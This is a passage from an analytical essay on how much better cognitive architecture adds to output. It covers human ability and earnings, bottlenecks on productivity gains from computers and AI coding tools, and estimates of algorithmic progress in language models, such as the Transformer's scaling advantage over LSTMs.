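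The plateau may not be general. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with similar records for Finnish men and found no levelling off. Average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged the 60th percentile of test scores, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th. Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. He also cites work showing that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score for visual reasoning became inventors, against fewer than 1% of those below the median.

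The Swedish result is a good reason not to assume that someone paid ten times as much produces ten times as much. It is less useful for judging whether ability raises output, because even a brilliant scientist may be badly paid.

Fame has the same problem as pay. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post on an AI forum, argues from the example of Albert Einstein, who in 1905 explained Brownian motion, proposed light quanta and published special relativity while working at the Swiss patent office. According to the post, Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and had a brain much like theirs, so small changes near the top must have very large effects.

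One reader objected that Einstein may only have made his discoveries first, and one can object to Chalmers's example of Turing in much the same way. A fairer measure of Einstein's output would be how much later others would have made the same discoveries. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity, so someone else might have found it within a few years. General relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915, might have taken much longer, so his lead may have been substantial even by this measure.

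Another reader suggested that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a small change in the settings of a human brain could unlock ability that most people don't need. AI developers already adjust their systems for abstract reasoning, so they would have less left to unlock. This resembles Christiano's argument about the human leap, and both are relevant mainly to sudden jumps.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

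In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He preferred a much longer line that starts with the mouse and the chimpanzee, then places the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, with a vast space beyond them. In his view, the two men differed at most by adjustments to the same brain design. Bostrom later used a version of this picture, and it became a standard way to explain why AI might pass quickly through the human range and keep improving.

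Einstein's brain may differ very little in design from the village idiot's, but that doesn't imply that AI developers will get from one level to the other quickly, since they use different machinery and methods.

The claim about time came under attack in 2025, after AI systems had spent several years somewhere between the two men. One critic said the biggest lesson of those years was that the "tiny gap" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He later explained that he had been wrong about how long the crossing would take, but he hadn't changed his mind about the space above Einstein, which several defenders said had always been the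 point of the picture.

Some defenders blamed the way developers train language models. The internet holds a great deal of writing by ordinary people and very little by geniuses, so a system that learns by imitation should reach an ordinary level quickly and then slow down. Others suggested that the models make up for mediocre thinking with enormous knowledge. On either account, the slow crossing would come from what the models learned and would be weak evidence of how far apart two human brains are.

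If o1 was the starting point, AI models took about two years to start producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. That is far slower than the days or weeks some people once expected, but much faster than the decades others expected.

Other critics reject the line itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that AI does not progress along a single path from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and beyond, because a system can be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. A forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, makes the same complaint, though one reader replied that the line might still describe the long-run trend. People's abilities rise together, so the g factor gives a rough common scale for them, but machines' abilities need not follow this pattern.

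A 2026 post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, nevertheless tries to measure the human range in units of compute. In its account, a person's chance of answering a test question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve with IQ, going from 10% to 90% over about 50 points. An AI system's chance of doing a task rises along a similar curve with effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, and going from 10% to 90% takes about a tenfold increase. By this comparison, 50 IQ points correspond to about ten times the effective compute. Nearly everyone falls within 45 points of the average, so the whole range corresponds to about 60 times the effective compute.

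On that estimate, the human range is surprisingly wide. No one's brain has 60 times the hardware of another's, so nearly all of the difference would have to come from better algorithms, better learning, better inborn starting points, or more of a person's neurons being used for abstract thought. Most of these count as architecture in the broad sense, so if the estimate is right, variations on a single design can produce gains equivalent to a large increase in compute.

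The exchange rate is very uncertain, though. The post gives a range of 25 to 100 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which would make the human range equivalent to an increase of between 8 and 4,000 times. It also cites a project that gives unpublished IQ questions to AI systems, whose best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year over that period, so scores rose only 15 to 20 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the human range would be equivalent to at least a 30,000-fold increase in compute. The post treats this rate as an underestimate because AI systems' skills are so uneven that a single score is misleading, but that unevenness also makes any conversion between the two scales doubtful.

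The returns to ability measured among people may not continue beyond the human range, which probably ends seven to nine standard deviations above the median. Everyone who has ever lived had a brain within the limits that birth and diet set. Redwood Research points out that the best researchers at an AI company appear to be much better than the median ones, so it would be odd for the returns to stop exactly where the human range does. It also allows that they might fall steeply only a little beyond that range.

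## What tools and cheaper computing have added to human work

The tools people think with have changed far more than their brains have. Writing lets people store information outside their heads, and a phone can now do more sums in a second than everyone alive could do on paper in a minute. Yet the pace of growth in living standards hardly reflects these changes. Someone who expects small gains from a better cognitive architecture can reasonably argue that if so much help with thinking added so little, a better way of thinking might not add much either.

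The record of tools and cheaper computing is mainly relevant to the conversion claim, that better thinking does little for real-world output. Yudkowsky's fixed-brain argument weakens the case for this claim, but doesn't explain why such powerful tools had such modest effects. The explanation matters because on some accounts better thinking would run into the same obstacles as the tools did, while on others the tools have made better thinking much more valuable.

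### The falling cost of calculation

In 1614 the Scottish mathematician John Napier published tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Instead of multiplying two seven-digit numbers, an astronomer could look up their logarithms, add them and look up the answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly said that logarithms doubled the astronomer's life by shortening the work. A doubling is a large gain, but if arithmetic took half of an astronomer's time, no calculating aid, not even a modern computer, could have achieved more.

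In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. Most of that improvement came after the Second World War. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the calculations per second a dollar buys in AI chips were growing by about 30% a year, or doubling roughly every two and a half years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that the boom in data centres has since raised the price of some components, such as memory chips.

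Economic growth shows no comparable change. According to Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold increase. Even if computing had caused all of that growth, which it did not, each tenfold improvement in computing would have raised income by only about 27%. Jones adds that although a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, nobody is 100 million times as productive.

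In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, roughly half the rate of the quarter-century after the Second World War, even though firms kept buying computers.

For a while the paradox seemed to be resolved. Between about 1995 and 2004, output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year, and many economists gave computers much of the credit. In the following decade, growth fell back to about 1.3% a year, while people were buying smartphones. So computers probably raised productivity, but late and for a limited time.

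Part of the delay came from the way firms worked. Research on computers bought between the 1970s and the 1990s found that they raised productivity only in firms that also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Official statistics also account for part of the gap, since Nordhaus found that they greatly understated how fast computing had become cheaper. But correcting the statistics could not turn a twentyfold rise in income into anything like a trillionfold one.

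Progress in the jobs that computers do has also been much slower than the growth in computing power. Thorstad's examples, from chess to weather prediction, come from a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in the five fields they examined, but each equal step of improvement required multiplying the amount of computing. Weather forecasts, for example, have gained about one day of useful range per decade, while forecasters' computers have become many times faster each decade.

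This is a difficulty for people who expect large gains. If a better design is equivalent to having ten times as much compute, then on Thompson's relationship it adds one more step, just as ten times as many chips would. It would add more only if it also raised the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute. How much a step matters is a separate question, and a day of forecasting is as hard to value as a rating point in chess. An extra day's warning might let a whole city leave before a hurricane, but it is almost useless for drizzle.

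### AI tools and programmers

Calculators help with one narrow kind of mental work. AI tools help with reading, writing and solving problems, so they should be better evidence of what happens when people get help with thinking in general. Researchers know most about how these tools affect programmers, who adopted them early and whose work leaves detailed records.

The early tools only suggested the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave such a tool to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 people, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most.

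METR used a different design to study experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first half of 2025, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. METR started a second experiment that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but the uncertainty range for each group included a slowdown of up to 9%.

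METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the benefit. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Leaving out such jobs makes the tool look weaker than it is.

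People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The two figures can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken two days. That counts as saving nearly two days, but she would never have spent two days on the dashboard because it wasn't worth that much to her.

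Even the lower figures may be too high. Programmers in the first experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident both had overstated the gain.

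### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by how many pull requests (batches of proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

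AI didn't cause all of that, since other things changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and corrected for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 10% when a developer first used the tools, then kept rising as they used them more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, both with wide uncertainty, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

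The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers withdrew changes after release no more often than before, so quality did not visibly collapse, but He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code was worth.

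### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further, towards the software that people use. They combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with data on when each person adopted AI tools. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from line-by-line suggestions to agents that work unattended, had increased their activity by very different amounts at different stages:

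| What developers produced | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 17.3 for lines of code to 2.8 for commits and 1.3 for releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity because AI tools can write long programs where short ones would do. Such padding is a less likely explanation for the fall between commits and releases, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready.

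The study also counted new applications in four online stores. The number has grown since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new applications hasn't risen, and a larger share of them have almost no users. Either the extra applications aren't very good or people take time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may have benefited more.

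Office workers also report gains from AI that do not fully reach their firms. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 people, which found that AI saved each of them about 11 hours a week but that they spent more than six hours checking and fixing its output. Three-quarters said they had become more productive, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains. An AI company sponsors the institute behind the survey, so any bias probably favours AI.

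Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity across the American economy is small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes a small effect almost inevitable. If AI made people 30% faster at a tenth of all work, it would save about 2.3% of working time, spread over several years.

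Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that spending on data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The spending adds little because firms import most of the equipment. If a company spends $100 on foreign chips, investment rises by $100, but so do imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. Furman leaves out any gain from workers using AI and describes the signs of one as "debatable and not large". The 0.3% would be the same if the data centres stood idle, so it doesn't measure the value of better thinking, although people sometimes cite it as though it did.

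### The other half of the job

Concluding from this evidence that more help with thinking brings little requires an unstated assumption about the work that the tools did not affect.

If a job takes 100 hours and a tool makes half of it 1,000 times as fast, that half shrinks from 50 hours to three minutes, the other half still takes 50 hours, and the whole job goes about twice as fast. A tool a million times as fast would do barely any better. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 described a similar limit for computers that split their work among many processors.

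Now suppose that something makes the other half ten times as fast. Without the tool, this would cut the job from 100 hours to 55, making it 1.8 times as fast. With the tool, it cuts the job from about 50 hours to about 5, making it 9.9 times as fast. The same improvement speeds up the whole job more than five times as much, because the tool has already removed nearly all the other work.

When a tool does its part of a job a thousand times faster but output only doubles, the tool doesn't reach about half of the original work, which people still do. We would see the same doubling whether improving that human half had become enormously valuable or nothing could ever improve it. Because the result is equally likely under both views, it can't favour either one.

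The order in which a tool and better thinking arrive also distorts how much credit each gets. If the tool comes first, it appears to double output, and better thinking then appears to multiply it by 9.9. If better thinking comes first, it appears to multiply output by only 1.8, and the tool by 10.9. Output rises 19.8-fold either way. A historian who measured each change when it arrived would give most of the credit to whichever came second, which is one more reason to distrust claims about architecture's share of progress.

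Evidence from software suggests the same pattern, although real jobs don't divide into two independent halves. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25. The elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra units of one input are useless on their own, like left shoes without right ones. At any value below one, increasing one input without limit while the other stays fixed still produces only a finite amount of output.

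Suppose output Y depends on X, the code that AI helps to write, and H, the human effort that follows. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If X and H both start at 1, multiplying X by 2.8, as the tools did with commits, raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Doubling H at the start would have raised output to 1.21, but once code is unlimited, doubling H doubles output. With these numbers, the tools have already produced nearly all the gain possible from more code, and have made improvements to the human part more valuable.

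Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008 while arguing with Hanson about Engelbart, whose tools had not made his team radically productive. Engelbart was right to praise cutting and pasting text. But if struggling with the typewriter is only a tenth as much of the work of writing as he supposed, a tool that promised a 20% improvement would deliver 2%. In Yudkowsky's view, the rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that word processors don't affect.

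Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment. The answer is surely no. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to know whether one gain helps produce the next, not how large a single gain is. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, might make itself 50% faster by processing its own code, but it can do so only once. Hanson's question is still the relevant one for the absolute size of the gains, and a few large one-time gains from tools would count in favour of helping people think.

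### When the rest is not thinking

The arithmetic assumed that better thinking could speed up all of the other half. Someone who expects small gains can answer that much of it consists of getting permission, persuading colleagues, or waiting for physical processes that intelligence can't speed up, such as cells growing or concrete setting.

How much this matters depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. In the same 100-hour job, let thinking make up different shares of the 50 hours that the tool doesn't touch, and let a better mind do that thinking ten times as fast:

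| Share of the remaining half that is thinking | Gain before the tool | Gain after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 times | 9.9 times |
| 90% | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |

The tool makes better thinking more valuable in every row, but the gain falls quickly as other obstacles take up more of the time. Even when 90% of the remaining work is thinking, the other 10% roughly halves the gain. The argument for large gains therefore holds only if nearly all of the remaining work is thinking, not just most of it, or if better thinking also reduces the rest.

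In software, the remaining work looks mostly mental. Reviewing a colleague's code means understanding it and imagining how it could fail, and deciding what to build is harder still. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months, so better software removed at least part of that bottleneck. The last stage in Demirer's data is different because new applications compete for the attention of people who already have plenty of applications, and a cleverer programmer can't give those people more time.

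Both reasoning and laboratory work can slow science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the group of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, needed nearly ten years to discover how certain superbugs pass on antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI system, without telling it the unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the team's own hypothesis. DeepMind says this would have saved the team years, but somebody would still have had to test the hypothesis on bacteria. The company therefore expects validation to become the new bottleneck, and validation requires both reasoning and laboratory work.

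Institutions can be a harder obstacle. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* reports that the number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure. It compares producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. If scientists win jobs and grants by publishing often, tools that help them publish more will mostly produce more papers. Better thinking might improve the papers, but it would not by itself change what universities reward.

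Better thinking can also reduce the amount of physical work that a result requires, even if it can't speed up that work. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually reaches patients. Someone who could predict failures well enough to raise that to two in ten would halve the number of trials per successful drug, although each trial would last just as long. Noahpinion gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors through many small tricks that its workers know but can't fully explain. An AI system that recorded everything such workers did might quickly find further improvements, even though the bottleneck in the factory looks physical. The saving has limits, since a scientist who needs only one experiment still has to wait for it to finish.

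### Weak links and past automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the argument about bottlenecks to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Their model treats production as many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. The tasks are weak links, meaning that all of them are essential, so the scarcest limits total output however plentiful the others become. Jones gives the example that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

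As computers improve, the price of computing falls about as fast as its use grows, so computing takes up only a few per cent of American output. Software is about 2% of output, and if tasks are poor enough substitutes for one another, unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. This estimate applies only to having more of the kind of software people already have, doing the tasks that software already does.

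Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs, a gap that compounds to nearly ninefold between 1950 and 2023. They calculate that if machines had improved just as quickly but firms had used them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, meaning growth beyond what came from adding workers and equipment.

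This finding suggests that better tools bring small gains when the set of tasks is fixed, but that better design can bring larger ones. A chip that is a thousand times as fast adds little if it does only the old tasks. A design that lets machines review code or choose experiments moves those tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and on Jones and Tonetti's figures such moves produced most of the growth. Some moves don't need a better cognitive architecture, as when the combine harvester took over threshing.

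The figures are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year. They call this step heroic and warn that the numbers may change. An error in the tool's answers would shift the 87%, though it would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion.

Their forecast is much more cautious than their account of past automation might suggest. If AI continues the general pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes eventually explode, but not until about 2060. In both cases machines help find new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth keeps accelerating. But the tasks that still need humans hold growth back until the last of them are automated.

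In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how much these links limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Both sides can agree that a few human tasks would hold back an otherwise automated economy, but they differ over how long people will keep doing those tasks. Earlier tools are a poor guide to how long that will be, because calculators and computers left decisions to people.

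## What better algorithms have added to AI

AI developers can change the design of a thinking system, run the old and new versions on the same hardware, and compare the results, which nobody can do with human brains. These experiments are the most direct evidence of what a better cognitive architecture adds, although most of them involve systems well below the human level.

### The compute-equivalent gain

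Researchers usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method uses compute C and a new method reaches the same performance with only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 1,000 units of compute and the new one takes 250, the gain is four.

The gain is a function of training compute, C, because it can change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A gain that grows with scale is worth more to developers with more compute, whereas a constant 1.1-fold gain would be worth the same as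 10% more chips to any developer.

Lewis's worry about scales matters less here, because a researcher only has to know when two systems perform equally well. A test that ranks systems correctly can show that even if nobody knows what the distances between its scores mean. But the measure only converts a better design into an equivalent amount of extra hardware, and doesn't show how much difference that hardware would have made. It also can't be used if no amount of compute would bring the old method up to the new level.

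### Estimates since 2013

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 MIRI report by the AI researcher Katja Grace, was an early comparison of gains from better algorithms and better hardware, in domains including chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Grace found that the gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and that they mostly came in small, fairly steady steps. Even 50% is a large gain, because if hardware doubles ten times, it becomes about 1,000 times as powerful, and five doublings from algorithms make a system 32 times as efficient on top of that.

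*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several later estimates, which deal with neural networks. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network that transformed image recognition in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law would have given about an 11-fold improvement over those seven years.

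For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of historical systems in 2024 and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months. The compute that developers used grew about ten-millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied a little under 40% of the combined growth, which agrees with Hanson's later ranking of hardware above architecture. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that cheaper transistors (Moore's law) gave only a 32-fold gain over a decade, far less than algorithms did, so most of the growth in compute must have come from buying many more chips, using more specialised ones and running them for longer.

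The 22,000-fold figure may be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the models with the most compute also tended to use it most efficiently, which makes the two effects hard to separate in historical records. Correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold, to a gain of roughly 2,000-fold in eleven years, which would still be very large.

Ho and colleagues later used the capability index instead of prediction loss and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study. According to Epoch AI, the method combines the rise in frontier models' capability with data on how much compute each model took, then estimates how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Index scores reflect everything developers do to a model, including reinforcement learning,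 so they should give a higher figure than prediction loss alone.

Some analysts have proposed much faster rates, up to about 60-fold a year. They measure how much less compute later models need to match the score of the first model to reach it. But the first developer to reach a score has often made up for poor methods with a great deal of compute. Suppose the best developers could have reached the score with 100 units of compute, a less efficient company got there first with 500, and a rival needs only 20 a year later. The compute needed has fallen 25-fold since the first model, but the best methods have improved only fivefold.

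Defenders of the higher figures reply that costs also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at score levels where the inefficient models don't affect the result. But at those levels too, later models are more likely to have trained on the test questions or to have had their training tuned to the test. These rates are a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve, though they may describe quite well how fast followers catch up with a leader.

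### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues, an MIT group that includes Neil Thompson, tried to find out which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain. They used ablation, which means removing or replacing one component of a working system to see how much worse it performs.

They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each variant, they tuned the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and recorded how much compute the model needed to reduce its prediction loss to 5.3. They chose that threshold because every variant could reach it.

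| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer rule for how each unit responds to its input (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of representing word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer method for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |

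None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to make what they call a Retro Transformer. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Across all the changes since the LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

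They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and someone testing the engine this way would overestimate how much engines have improved. The same thing may happen when researchers put one old component into a modern network.

This weakens the argument that many small improvements add up to a very large one. A hundred improvements of 5% make a system 130 times better only if they multiply fully. The combined gain here was about a third smaller than predicted on a log scale. If the hundred improvements overlapped to the same degree, they would make the system only about 26 times better.

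Gundlach and colleagues then used estimates from other studies for things they couldn't easily test: about twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better training data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gives about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

### A lead that grows with compute

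Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design so that the older LSTMs would not lose merely because of a poorly chosen rate.

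In both designs, loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

They put the lowest possible loss at 1.9. The exponent α describes how quickly the loss above that level falls as compute increases. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so a tenfold increase in compute cut that part of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

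Setting the two curves equal gives a gain f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Extending the curves to the amount of compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

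By contrast, the Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the small changes since 2017 gave about the same proportional gain at any scale.

Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any increase into a larger model, so that a developer with ten times the budget would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow about equally.

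A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues implies that a developer who followed the old advice would waste almost no compute at around 10¹⁹ operations, but nearly three-quarters of it at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a 2023 training budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because it didn't matter much until training runs became huge.

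At the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they include, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total, or 88% with the correction added. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times as large, and the difference could be due to better data, changes the group didn't test, or errors in either figure.

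### How far the extrapolation reaches

The models in these experiments were tiny and very bad at predicting text. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about half a per cent. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. A 2023 training budget is more than 100,000 times the 10¹⁷ operations that the group treats as within its experimental range, so the 352-fold figure depends on two fitted curves staying straight on a logarithmic scale far beyond that range.

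Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curve fixed to a loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With a cruder method that also shifted the curve within the experimental range, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the finding that it came mainly from a few changes is much more secure than the estimate of its size.

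The LSTM's results could also understate what it can do, because researchers spent years working out how best to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers, or even change the slope. Similarly, plain gradient descent seemed hopeless for training Transformers until somebody found settings that nearly closed its gap with the usual optimizers.

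A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but some studies of other architectures found little change in the exponent. The 77-fold gain for 2017 is close to the 60-fold gain that Ho's team attributed to the same change, and somewhat above another group's estimate of 20-fold to 50-fold at 10¹⁹ operations. These estimates agree well enough to make a large gain in 2017 credible, but the 352-fold gain for 2023 has much less support.

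A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six components. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, whose developers published their methods, use many others, such as training a model to predict several tokens ahead and a mixture of experts with 256 specialised parts, eight of which handle each token. The objection is fair, because the study stops at 2023 and can't show that later changes were small. But a long list of changes doesn't show that their gains were large, and if they overlap as much as the tested ones did, their combined gain is well below the product of their individual gains.

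### Many small changes and one large one

Nearly every change in the table helps less than doubling the number of chips, and the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. This supports the view that gains are small, and it is what Hanson said about innovation. But one change of architecture, which a survey of typical improvements would have missed, helped many times more than all the others put together, and this supports the view that gains can be large.

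The Transformer also looks like the kind of large, "chunky" insight that Hanson thought would be rare. But it gave no one a lasting lead. Google published the design, and other companies adopted it, including OpenAI, which used it to build the GPT models. The design improved AI enormously but gave Google only a fairly small advantage over its competitors, which is roughly how Hanson expected competition between AI developers to go.

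Limited computing power may explain why experienced researchers came to think that architecture hardly matters, as Hanson did in his nine years in AI. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM disappears when computation falls to around 10¹³ operations. A good workstation of about 1990, doing some ten million operations a second, would have needed twelve days for that many. Anyone able to test both designs on it would probably have found them about equally good.

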